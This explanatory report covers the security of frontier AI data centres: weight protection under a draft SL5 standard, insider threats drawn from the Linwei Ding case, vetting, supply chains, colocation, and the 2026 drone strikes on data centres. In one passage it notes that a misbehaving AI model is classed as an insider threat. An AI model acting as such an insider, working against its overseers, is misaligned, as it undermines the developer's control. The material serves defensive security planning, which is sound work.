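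The draft SL5 standard doesn't allow this. It prohibits direct network connections between weight enclaves at different sites, and anything too large for the egress limit has to travel on encrypted drives. A courier who carries a two-terabyte drive once a day moves an average of 185 million bits a second, and could carry many drives at once. The delay is therefore a bigger problem than the amount of data. The sites in the example would combine their updates once a day instead of 2,880 times, which is a very different way to train a model and might produce a worse one.

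Thiergart and colleagues list this among their main open questions. One possibility they mention, and call speculative, is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, with the sites exchanging updates by drive each day. It may work better with couriers than other kinds of training would, because each site can spend hours generating and scoring attempts on its own. But the drives would leave the red zones every day, and the developer would have to protect the drives and the keys that unlock them.

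The paper says the rule might be relaxed if someone could show that long-distance links are safe from states, but that it is unclear whether even several encryption devices in a row would be enough. A fast link would also weaken the egress limit. At 533 billion bits a second, an attacker who got past the encryption could copy the full weights in 30 seconds.

RAND's design avoids the problem of links between sites because it isn't meant for training. An owner could fairly easily run the same finished model at several secure inference sites, since the copies don't need to communicate, although each site would give thieves another target. But if a spy copies the weights at a less secure training site, moving the finished model into a secure inference data centre won't undo the theft. Until someone solves the problem of links, a developer that wants SL5 protection throughout training will probably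 need one site with enough power for the whole run.

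## People and equipment allowed inside

Authorised access is the owner's permission to enter a place, handle equipment or use a system. Fences, guards and locks keep out people without this permission, but they do little to stop someone who has it and misuses it. An engineer with a valid badge sets off no alarm. A server that arrives on schedule with the right paperwork doesn't either, because staff carry it past every barrier themselves.

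A data centre can't run without letting people and equipment in. Its owner can only limit how many come in, how much each person can do alone, and how long misuse goes unnoticed.

### Kinds of insider

A malicious insider intends to do harm or make money. Some join with honest intentions and change later because of debt, a grievance or a better offer, while others take the job on behalf of a spy agency or a competitor. Background checks before hiring work better against a planted employee, whose history may contain something false, than against someone who has nothing to hide yet.

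Insiders can be coerced or deceived into betraying the company. A foreign intelligence service may threaten an employee's relatives, or a caller may pose as a colleague who urgently needs help. Training helps against deception. Letting staff report pressure without losing their jobs probably helps more against coercion, since an employee being pressured over a debt has a reason to keep quiet if they expect to be dismissed for admitting to it.

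An outsider can also use an insider's password or badge without the insider knowing. Vetting does not prevent this, because the employee may be trustworthy. The defence is to tie access to the person, for example by requiring a fingerprint as well as a badge.

Thiergart and colleagues also class a misbehaving AI model as an insider, and expect defences against states to cover much of that threat too.

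### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers while secretly working with two Chinese start-ups. The case concerned trade secrets, not model weights, and he transferred the files over the network instead of physically carrying them out. However, the case is unusually well documented and shows how several ordinary controls performed against one employee.

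Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its accelerators. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleges that he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. The original charges put the number at more than 500, according to the department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. The files described Google's own accelerators, its GPU systems, a custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine.

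About three weeks after the first upload, a Chinese start-up emailed Ding about a job as chief technology officer at roughly $14,800 a month. He spent almost five months in China from October 2022, where he met investors. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which cited experience with Google's platform in one document and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

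The table compares Google's controls, as the indictment describes them, with what happened.

| Google's control | What happened |
|---|---|
| Software monitored certain transfers out of the network | Ding pasted the contents into a notes application and uploaded them as PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection |
| Only staff whose work required it could open the most sensitive files | Ding's work required it |
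| Badge readers recorded who entered the building | A colleague scanned Ding's badge on 4, 6 and 8 December 2023, while he was in China |
| Cameras covered most entrances | They recorded the colleague, but investigators reviewed the footage only around 29 December |
| The employment agreement barred competing work | Ding signed it and broke it |

The colleague told Google that Ding had asked for the scans so that he would appear to be at work. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* identifies the colleague as an intern. Google also had an automatic alert for when an employee's badge and network login appeared in different places. A false badge scan could therefore have exposed Ding if he had logged in from a Chinese address the same day, but the indictment mentions no such alert in December.

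Google first noticed a problem when Ding uploaded more files from China on 2 December. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He didn't mention the earlier uploads. Google found them around 29 December, 19 months after the first one, when it searched his network history after learning that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* adds that he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, which was after he signed the statement. Google's logs already held evidence of the earlier uploads on 8 December. If Google had searched them then instead of relying on a signed statement, it might have prevented the download.

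An egress limit wouldn't have helped much, because design documents are much smaller than weights. The material described to the jury ran to more than 2,000 pages. At 3,000 characters a page, that is six megabytes of plain text, which would pass through a 1 Mbit/s limit in 48 seconds.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that his lawyers had argued that the documents weren't legally trade secrets and that being a bad employee isn't a crime. In August Judge Vince Chhabria let the theft counts stand but threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex Google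 engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*.

Prosecutors asked for Ding to serve nearly six years in prison, according to Atkins (2026) in *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to 12 months less a day. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* says the judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low for the seriousness of the theft. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine that NDTV Profit reports as $25,000 and Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports as $2,500.

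The government is appealing over the espionage counts (Associated Press, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, along with the start-up programme that had invested in it and three related firms. As the ruling stands, the case is evidence of what a self-interested employee can do, a threat RAND would put in OC3. An insider with help from a foreign intelligence service would probably be harder to catch.

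### Vetting and the two-person rule

A background check in 2019 would probably not have stopped Ding, whose first known upload came three years after he started work. Thiergart and colleagues therefore combine vetting with repeated checks, monitoring and limits on what anyone can do alone. They assign every job at a developer to one of five sensitivity levels, based on its access to protected models and critical infrastructure.

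| Level | Checks | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| 1, ordinary company access | Background disclosure form; repeat screening every 18 months; periodic criminal checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement; consent to monitoring |
| 2 | As level 1, with screening somewhat more often | As level 1 |
| 3 | Closer monitoring | Also report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Also interviews with the employee and with referees | Also give notice of travel; accept that some actions need two people |
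| 5, custodians of the weights | As level 4, with screening every 13 months and intensive monitoring | Also special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving |

The disclosure form is modelled on the SF-86, the questionnaire for US government security clearances. A company can check the answers only against sources that private employers may lawfully use, which don't include intelligence files. Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearance, but they admit that it may not be enough against the most capable states. Developers might need government help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. The draft lists this issue first among its open questions.

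Repeat screening also leaves gaps. Ding's main series of uploads lasted about eleven and a half months. If it had started at a random point between checks, the chance of a check taking place during it would have been 87 per cent at level 5 and 63 per cent at level 1. The check would then have had to uncover a second job that he was hiding. The draft therefore also calls for continuous monitoring, with a team drawn from information security, personnel security, physical security, legal and human resources.

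The two-person rule limits the damage when all these checks fail. Machines handle protected information in areas called red zones. Only level 5 staff may enter a red zone without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be there at all times. Everyone else, including suppliers and level 4 staff, needs a level 5 escort throughout, and the company logs everything they do. Operations on the weights also need approval from two people, at least one of them a level 5 custodian. Software can enforce this by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone.

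The two-person rule works best when there are few custodians. Suppose each has a 1 per cent chance of working for an attacker, independently of the others. Among 50 custodians, the chance that at least one does is about 39 per cent, and the chance that at least two do is about 9 per cent. Among ten custodians, the figures are about 10 per cent and 0.4 per cent. Changing the pairs at random also helps, because two dishonest custodians can't count on working together.

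People aren't independent, though. They become friends, cover for each other and stop watching after many uneventful shifts. The colleague who scanned Ding's badge did him a favour, and nothing in the indictment suggests that the colleague knew about the theft. A second person who trusts the first may sign or look away just as readily. The rule is also expensive. Keeping two people in one room around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or at least nine full-time staff, before allowing for holidays, sickness or escorting.

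### Privacy, discrimination and recruitment

Employees have good reasons to object to this much scrutiny. US government guidance reprinted in the draft recommends using personnel records, since conflicts with colleagues often precede some kinds of insider crime, but it also warns of significant privacy concerns and recommends involving lawyers. Monitoring can also lead to false accusations. If five of a company's 5,000 employees are stealing, a system that flags 90 per cent of thieves and 1 per cent of everyone else would flag four or five thieves and about 50 innocent people. A flag can therefore justify a discreet look at the logs, but not a suspension.

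Employment law limits some measures. US federal law stops most private employers from using lie detectors. California, where several frontier developers are based, voids most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, so the level 5 restrictions on former staff may do little more there than require confidentiality. Rules on criminal records and workplace monitoring also differ between countries, and Thiergart and colleagues leave these differences to a separate document.

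Discrimination is the most serious objection. Ding is a Chinese national, and a company might respond to his case by avoiding Chinese applicants. US law generally forbids private employers to reject people because of their national origin, with narrow exceptions for some government-related work. Suspicion has also fallen on the wrong people in recent years. According to The Wire China, prosecutors brought mostly unsuccessful cases against US academics of Chinese origin under the first Trump administration's "China Initiative". Rights groups criticised the cases, and the Biden administration ended the programme in 2022.

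It is best to judge employees by their conduct rather than their nationality. Ding's uploads, undisclosed company and false badge records were all grounds for suspicion regardless of his nationality, and foreign intelligence services can recruit people of any nationality. A rule that everyone must report foreign contacts still burdens employees with families abroad more than others, and those employees may also be easier for a foreign government to threaten. A developer can reduce the unfairness by treating such reports as routine and offering help to anyone under pressure.

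Strict vetting may also drive researchers to competitors. Thiergart and colleagues reserve the heaviest requirements for level 5, which they describe as a role for custodians of the weights, so most staff should not face them. But their access rule seems to weaken this limit, because everyone who uses the isolated network must do so from a red zone, where anyone below level 5 needs an escort. The developer would have to either pay for a great deal of escorting or clear many ordinary researchers to level 5, which would enlarge the group it has to trust completely. A common standard for all developers would at least stop competitors from attracting staff with lighter vetting.

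### Builders, contractors and cleaners

Many of the people who enter a data centre don't work for its owner. Cleaning is good cover for intruders such as those at Sumitomo Mitsui, because cleaners work at night, visit every room and attract little attention. An owner can avoid much of the risk by locking the racks during cleaning, or by having vetted staff clean the most sensitive rooms.

Builders can hide devices in a data centre's walls that remain there after the model weights arrive. In the 1980s the United States discovered that Soviet workers had built listening devices into the structure of its new embassy in Moscow. Some were inside concrete parts that the workers had cast elsewhere, out of sight of American inspectors. The United States eventually had American workers remove and rebuild the top floors. It would cost an AI company much less to inspect walls and ducts before closing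 them, and to pick building materials at random from a supplier's general stock so that nobody knows in advance which pieces will end up in the building.

Maintenance is harder to control because it never ends. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, write that data centres swap servers constantly, often using local contractors on short assignments. An escort helps only if they understand the work. A guard can confirm that a technician went to the right rack and replaced one part, but may not know whether the new part is genuine. One solution is for contractors to leave sealed spare parts at the door and for the developer's own engineers to fit them. This reduces the number of outsiders near the machines, though the developer still has to trust the parts.

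### Equipment on its way in and out

In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a leaked NSA document that described staff intercepting network equipment on its way to customers, adding hidden surveillance devices and sending it on. The document is strong evidence that a capable state has tampered with equipment in transit, but it isn't evidence of tampering with AI servers. In 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese spies had added tiny chips to server boards made by the American company Supermicro. Supermicro denied it, as did Apple and Amazon, two of the reported victims. *Bloomberg* stood by its story, but the claim remains unproven because nobody has publicly produced one of the chips.

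Counterfeit parts reach even careful buyers. In 2024 a US court sentenced Onur Aksoy, a Florida businessman, to six and a half years in prison for selling fake Cisco network equipment, some of which ended up with the US military. His motive was profit. In 2020 F-Secure took apart two counterfeit Cisco switches and found that they bypassed a check on their software, but it found no back door. Counterfeits are therefore more likely to fail than to be used for spying. They still matter to security, because a seller who can pass off a counterfeit could also pass off equipment that has been deliberately compromised.

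Thiergart and colleagues call for checks on where components come from, how they are configured and whether they show physical signs of tampering. They ask the developer to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. The tests should confirm that the host server can't read the accelerator's memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware.

Inspecting a random sample of a delivery will usually reveal a bad batch but can easily miss a single altered device. If 5 per cent of a delivery of 10,000 accelerators is counterfeit, a random sample of 100 will include at least one fake more than 99 per cent of the time. If a spy has altered only ten of the 10,000, a sample of 500 has a 40 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and the inspector would still have to recognise the alteration. Sealed shipments, trusted couriers and orders that don't reveal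 the destination protect a developer better than sampling does against a targeted attack.

The draft also requires suppliers to pass security rules on to their own subcontractors, and asks for several sources of each critical component where possible. This may not be possible for accelerators, the most important component, because few companies make ones fit for training frontier models. Even if a developer buys from two chip makers, both may depend on the same factory.

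Equipment is also a risk when it leaves. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined the bank Morgan Stanley $35 million for failing to protect customer data. Among other failures, the bank had hired a moving company with no experience of destroying data to dispose of thousands of drives and servers. Some of the devices appeared on an internet auction site with unencrypted customer data still on them. A discarded drive that holds a checkpoint could expose a model's weights in the same way.

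If 1 per cent of a data centre's 20,000 drives fail each year, it has 200 broken drives to dispose of. Staff often can't wipe a broken drive, because it no longer responds to commands, but a specialist may still recover data from it. Encrypting every drive from its first day avoids this problem, because staff then only have to destroy the key. The company can also shred the most sensitive drives on site, with two people watching, and check the serial numbers against its inventory. It should not return failed drives to the manufacturer, even if that means giving up the warranty.

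### When a rival rents the next rack

In a colocation centre, the landlord's entrance checks can correctly admit a competitor's engineers, because the competitor rents space there too. In the four-layer example used to explain Sandia's method, such a person would have only the rack left to get through, which would take two minutes, while the guards need five to respond. The developer therefore has to build its own perimeter inside the landlord's. A wire cage with a good lock would add some delay, but the SL5 draft requires a separate room for a red zone.

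A tenant may be able to spy on a server in the next rack without opening anything, by picking up the signals it emits. A receiver one metre from an unshielded server picks up roughly 900 times as much signal power as one 30 metres away, and a tenant can legitimately keep electronic equipment running that close for years.

Shah, a former national security official at the US Department of Commerce, and Feldman wrote about this risk on the national security website Lawfare in September 2026. They say colocation accounts for more than 90 per cent of the world's public data centres but only about a fifth of computing capacity. The smaller figure is probably the better guide to the risk, since AI companies care about capacity and many of the largest sites have a single tenant. Chinese and American companies are both expanding in Southeast Asia, where space is scarce, and landlords rarely reveal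 who else is renting. Shah and Feldman worry that an American developer's equipment could end up inches away from that of a Chinese company subject to China's intelligence laws.

Colocation gives tenants an opportunity to steal weights, but the argument for this risk includes no example of a tenant who did so. The first case cited is a Chinese-owned facility near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming, which US officials shut down in 2024 because they feared its location would allow surveillance. Another example is flaws in virtualisation software that let one customer see another's data. These mostly matter when customers share a server, as in a cloud, and colocation tenants usually bring their own. Shared cooling and building management systems are a more likely route between tenants.

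The US government has considered several remedies. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers verify the identity of customers who train AI models, and a rule from January 2025 would have required companies to keep weights on servers separate from other companies' data. Shah and Feldman describe both as effectively dead. In early 2026 the Trump administration also shelved a draft restriction on Chinese equipment in US data centres. Shah and Feldman attribute this decision to a wish to avoid antagonising China after a dispute over rare earths.

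They propose that the government use its existing powers to block some foreign ownership of data centres and ban equipment from adversaries. They also want minimum standards for access, staff screening and hardware checks at sites with sensitive AI projects. These measures would work best in the United States, where regulators can enforce them. For sites abroad, they mainly advise developers to find out who their neighbours are before signing a lease.

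That advice is sensible and costs little to follow, but a friendly neighbour can leave, and a hostile company can rent through a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name. The developer could ask for a clause in its lease requiring the landlord to give notice of new neighbours. Renting a whole hall, with its own entrance and staff, gives more lasting protection because it keeps all other tenants away from the racks. The developer would still share the building's power, cooling and loading dock, and the landlord's technicians would still need to enter the hall.

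## Attacks meant to disable a data centre

A saboteur who only wants to disable a data centre doesn't need a badge, a password or a rented rack, and can attack from outside the fence or from another country. Sandia's rule of timely detection is little help against a drone, because fences and doors don't delay it and guards usually can't stop it.

Before 2026, the threat came mostly from lone bombers and vandals. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf, and that autumn Russia and Ukraine attacked each other's data centres.

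### Power, cooling and cables

Some of a data hall's power, cooling and network equipment is outside its walls. Transformers stand in an open yard, cooling equipment is often on the roof, and fibre-optic cables run for kilometres under public roads. Owners install batteries, diesel generators, spare pumps and second cable routes, mainly to protect against accidents such as a storm or a digger cutting a cable. If the main equipment and the spare are side by side, an attacker can hit both at once.

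Generators are also harder to rely on at the scale of AI data centres. They produce roughly four kilowatt-hours of electricity from a litre of diesel, so a site drawing 100 megawatts would burn about 600,000 litres a day, or 20 road tankers of 30,000 litres each. A one-gigawatt campus would need 200 tankers a day. A developer might reasonably let training stop in an emergency and save the fuel for serving customers.

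A loss of cooling is more urgent. In ten minutes, a 100-megawatt hall produces enough heat to warm 1,400 cubic metres of water by 10°C. A large tank of cold water can therefore give staff time to restart the pumps or shut the machines down safely, but it can't replace a destroyed cooling plant.

A 2013 attack in California hit two of these targets. One or more gunmen cut fibre-optic cables near the Metcalf electricity substation, outside San Jose, then shot at its transformers, damaging 17 at a cost of about $15 million. The police never identified anyone responsible. The utility avoided a blackout by rerouting power. A data centre that depended on one substation might have lost grid power for a long time, since a large transformer often takes two years or more to replace. In November 2026 Russia's defence ministry said its drones had hit electricity substations and the server rooms of MKM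 Telecom, a Ukrainian data centre, according to Kommersant's *«Герани» поразили дата-центр и объекты энергетики на Украине*.

Data centre owners can build walls around transformers, keep a spare, connect to a second substation some distance away and bring cables in by separate routes. But much of this equipment belongs to electricity or telecoms companies, so the data centre owner may have to pay them to protect it.

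### The Pendley plot

In 2021 Seth Pendley, a Texan, planned to blow up an Amazon data centre in Ashburn, Virginia. According to the US Department of Justice, he hoped to "kill off about 70% of the internet". Someone who had seen his posts on a militia forum told the FBI. He looked for explosives, and in April an undercover FBI employee gave him fake devices. The FBI then arrested him, and a judge later sentenced him to ten years in prison.

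Pendley greatly overestimated what one bomb could do, because cloud providers spread their services over many buildings, but he easily found out where the building was. A tip-off and an undercover operation stopped him before he reached the site, so its defences were not tested. Defenders usually hope to stop amateurs this way, because amateurs often have to ask strangers for help. This is much less reliable against a state, which already has its own explosives.

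### The strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf

Technology Magazine's *Iran-US-Israel War* dates the first strikes to 1 March 2026, when Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli attacks. Drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. According to AWS, quoted in Fortune (2026), the strikes damaged the buildings, disrupted their power and in some cases set off fire suppression, which caused further water damage.

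AWS first reported that "objects" had hit a site and caused sparks and fire. According to The Stack, AWS did not mention drones until nearly 36 hours after it first reported disruption. Customers therefore had to decide whether to move their work before they knew the cause. AWS advised them to recover from remote backups in other regions, "ideally in Europe", 404 Media reported.

The Bahrain sites fared worst. A cloud region is divided into availability zones (AZs), each made up of one or more data centres, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. A Reuters report in the Times of Israel, *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, says that a second Bahraini zone failed in April and made the whole region unavailable. Most customers had moved out by then. In September AWS stopped trying to recover what remained there, along with anything stored only in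 one of its three UAE zones. It said the damage in Bahrain had "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand".

There is little doubt about Iran's part in the March attacks, but some details are uncertain. Delo's *Podatkovni centri so nova tarča v vojaških spopadih* calls the UAE strikes the first deliberate wartime attack on large data centres, and says it is unclear whether Iran also meant to hit the one in Bahrain. On 21 July Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Altawell (2026), in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, reported that nobody could independently verify this. Amazon's Bahrain region had been out of service since April, so the missiles, if they hit, did not start the outage.

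There is no public evidence that a developer was training a frontier model at these sites. The National (2026) lists the affected customers as businesses, financial institutions and government bodies. The strikes' main effect on AI has been on plans for new sites. Iran has threatened Stargate UAE, part of a planned five-gigawatt campus where OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the capacity. *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* (Tom's Hardware) reports that nobody had signed a lease more than a year after the announcement. The UAE is now considering smaller, scattered sites, some of them underground.

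### The strikes in Ukraine and Russia

Russia began a series of strikes on Ukrainian data centres in September 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers* reports that Russia damaged or destroyed sites belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies between 23 September and early October. One attack briefly cut off the internet for 100,000 households, according to The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*.

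CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026) reports a drone attack on a data centre in Dnipro on the night of 2 December. Russia's defence ministry said the site gave Ukraine's forces the connections they needed to process intelligence and satellite images. The ministry has given similar reasons for several earlier strikes, without mentioning the training of AI models. Its claims about military use are hard to check, and it has an obvious motive for making them. Under the laws of war, a civilian building can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action. An operator that hosts military work alongside civilian work may therefore put both at risk.

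Ukraine struck back in October at Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, and then at Sberbank, the country's largest bank. The dates in the table come from 1news.az's *Yandex lost some Cloud customer data after strikes*. The descriptions of the damage come from Benson (2026), *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, and from later reports on Sberbank.

| Site | Date | Effect | Large AI computers there |
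|---|---|---|---|
| Yandex, Sasovo | 8 October | All operations stopped | Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, which have trained YandexGPT |
| Yandex, Kaluga | 9 October | Several modules disabled | None of Yandex's three supercomputers |
| Yandex, Vladimir | 11 October | Whole site offline | Galushkin |
| Sberbank, Balakovo | 14 October | Building hit during construction | None yet; planned home of Russia's largest supercomputer |

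Yandex lost three of its five data centres in four nights. Millions of people had trouble with email, payments and maps, and websites that rented space from the company failed too. After the first strike alone, Yandex's network connectivity fell to about 70 per cent of normal, according to *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026). *Ukrainian drones strike a Russian bank’s data center for the first time* (Mediasat, 2026) reports that rebuilding could take up to six months if there are no further attacks.

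Yandex later recovered 97.16 per cent of its cloud customers' data. The company blamed the remaining loss on ruined equipment and on customers who had no backups on its platform, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026).

President Zelensky did not explicitly claim the strikes, but he said that Ukraine responds "in mirror-like fashion" to attacks on its own data centres. At first it was unclear whether the data centre was the target. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* noted that the Sasovo site shares its grounds with a machine-tool factory that supplies Russia's defence industry. Strikes on two more Yandex sites in the next three days made it much more likely that Ukraine was targeting the data centres.

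The effect of the strikes on Russian AI is unclear. The Council on Foreign Relations article *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* predicted that they would set Russia back, because the supercomputers use NVIDIA A100 accelerators, which sanctions make hard to replace. Ten days later Yandex said that all three machines had survived and that it had moved them, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). The claim is plausible, since a fire can close a building without reaching every room, but outsiders can't easily check it and Yandex had investors to reassure. The machines were still out of service at the time, so the attacks had at least interrupted their work.

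The attack on Sberbank's data centre killed one person in Balakovo and damaged several homes, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia's largest Sberbank data center* (2026). Sberbank's services kept running, probably because the site wasn't due to open until 2027. According to Teodoreanu's *Atacuri cu drone în Rusia* (2026), some Russian commentators instead took this as a sign that the bank guards its sites better than Yandex does. Mediasat puts the project's value at 30 billion roubles, or about $360 million, but nobody has published the cost of the damage.

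### Backups and spare capacity

In both wars, customers who kept copies of their data elsewhere did far better than those who didn't. Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, said the cheapest way to protect data is to store copies in different regions, though companies often save money by keeping them in the same one (Jones, 2026, *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*).

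Bahrain shows why the distance between copies matters. Suppose a region has a 5 per cent chance of war in a given year, and that in a war each of two sites has an even chance of being destroyed. Each site then has a 2.5 per cent chance of being lost. The chance of losing both is 1.25 per cent, because one war threatens both sites. That is 20 times the roughly 0.06 per cent an owner would calculate by treating the sites as independent.

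Backups are cheap for an AI developer, since the two-terabyte model in the earlier example fits on one portable drive. A developer that sends a copy of its training run to another region every day loses at most about a day's work if the site burns down. The developer should encrypt the copy and store the key separately.

Secrecy makes this harder at the strictest sites. A developer that follows the draft SL5 standard has to send each full copy out by courier. If it is reluctant to have drives in transit, it will send copies less often and risk losing more work.

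A copy of the weights is useless without accelerators to run it, and spare accelerators are expensive. If a company has several sites of equal size and wants to keep all its services going after losing some of them, then:

highest safe load = (number of sites − number lost) ÷ number of sites

A company with five sites that prepares to lose one can run them at 80 per cent of capacity. If it prepares to lose three, the number Yandex lost, it can use only 40 per cent, and few companies could afford to leave 60 per cent of their accelerators idle. A better plan is to decide in advance which work can stop. Training and internal research can usually wait, but a hospital that uses the model may not be able to.

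Since the strikes, Yandex has switched backups on by default for new virtual machines and opened another zone without revealing where it is, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* adds that customers can still turn the backups off. 1news.az reports that right after the second strike, Yandex added a contract clause denying liability for outages caused by drones or shelling.

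### Distance, blast protection and building underground

The oldest defence against a vehicle bomb is to keep vehicles away. The peak pressure of a blast depends on the distance divided by the cube root of the weight of explosive, so doubling the distance between the road and the wall allows the wall to withstand about eight times as much explosive. Bollards and a wide strip of empty land are cheap in the countryside, where many of the new AI sites are, but they do not stop attacks from the air.

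John Bekisz, of the security consultancy Guidepost, told Jones that data centres also use blast-proof windows, reinforced doors and vehicle barriers, mainly because of terrorism, and that missiles had "not been the top priority". Owners can put steel mesh over transformers and rooftop cooling equipment so that a small drone explodes before it reaches them. They can also divide halls with fire-resistant walls and limit how far sprinkler water can spread, which might have reduced some of the damage in the Gulf. A large missile would go through most of these defences.

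An owner could also try to hide the building. The Council on Foreign Relations article notes that data centres are hard to conceal, and an AI campus is harder than most because of its power lines and large heat output. Yandex's undisclosed site may be safer than one with a published address, but probably only until someone finds it.

Building underground is the most expensive option. Larry Hall, who owns the American bunker company Survival Condo, told Jones that an underground data centre built to survive nuclear attack costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, twice as much as a new building above ground. The shell of a 100,000-square-foot data centre, roughly the historical average size, would cost more than $200 million before power, cooling and servers. Hall also estimated that construction would take more than three years, compared with one and a half to three years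 above ground. He sells bunkers and has an interest in making them sound affordable, so the real difference in cost may be larger. An existing bunker can be much cheaper. His company priced one of 54,000 square feet at $45 million, or about $830 per square foot.

The extra $100 million or so is small compared with the price of the accelerators in a large AI site, which can cost billions. The delay from building underground may be a bigger objection, because accelerators go out of date within a few years. An underground site also needs electricity, cooling and cables from the surface, so it has to shut down if its cooling towers are destroyed, although its machines and data survive. This makes underground space most attractive for backups and small essential services. Ukraine is moving digital infrastructure underground anyway, because it faces repeated attacks and has few safer places to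 put it.

### Who may stop a drone

Private companies can watch for drones with cameras and radar, cover exposed equipment, shut down in an orderly way and call the police. In the United States they generally can't shoot a drone down, because federal law treats drones as aircraft and makes damaging an aircraft a crime. They also can't jam its radio link, since private jamming is illegal and can disrupt emergency services, phones and navigation. Using a detector that intercepts the messages between a drone and its pilot is legally risky too. Congress has given the power to disable drones to certain federal agencies and, more recently, to some trained state and local police, but not to ordinary companies.

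The rules can change in wartime. Ukraine has let some companies form air-defence groups under military command. Russia has made owners more responsible for protecting their sites. The Free Press Journal reports that in August 2026 President Putin gave the state the power to take over critically important infrastructure that it judges poorly protected against drones.

Even an owner with legal permission would struggle against a large attack. If a defence stops 90 per cent of drones and 20 arrive, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. If it stops 99 per cent, the chance is still about 18 per cent. Defence can also cost far more than attack. A missile for the American Patriot air-defence system costs around $4 million, as much as 80 to 200 Iranian Shahed drones at common estimates of $20,000 to $50,000 each. Ukraine's interceptor drones are much cheaper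 than Patriot missiles, but a defender using them still needs radar, trained crews and a way to avoid hitting friendly aircraft.

Only a state can provide air defence over a whole region, threaten retaliation or negotiate a ceasefire. Jones cites Jesse Marks, who argues that Gulf states should defend data centres as they already defend oil refineries and desalination plants. This seems right for sites that a country depends on, whether or not the law designates them as critical infrastructure. But a government with too few interceptors will have to choose between a data centre and a power station, and people can usually go longer without a chatbot than without electricity. An operator deciding where to build should therefore ask which targets the local air force would protect first.

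### The argument that sabotage could prevent a race

The strikes of 2026 also bear on a theory about why powerful states might hold back from building the most dangerous AI systems. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war that would destroy both. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

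1. A state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, could dominate every other state. If it lost control of the system, it would endanger everyone.
2. Its rivals would therefore see an all-out attempt to build one as a threat to their survival.
3. The rivals could find out about the attempt, because it would need huge data centres and many staff.
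4. They could also disable it, starting with covert hacking and going as far as attacks on power plants or the data centres themselves.
5. A state that expects this has little to gain from making the attempt.
6. So as long as each leading state can sabotage the others, none of them will race for sole control.

The 2026 attacks support part of premise 4. Drones costing tens of thousands of dollars closed data centres worth hundreds of millions, and no owner could hide or move the buildings in time. But closing a building doesn't necessarily stop an AI project. If Yandex is right about its supercomputers, its main training machines survived the loss of the buildings around them. A developer with copies of its weights and code elsewhere could resume wherever it found enough accelerators. Supporters can reply that accelerators are scarce and that a delay of several months may be enough. The saboteur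 would then have to be willing to attack again each time the project recovered.

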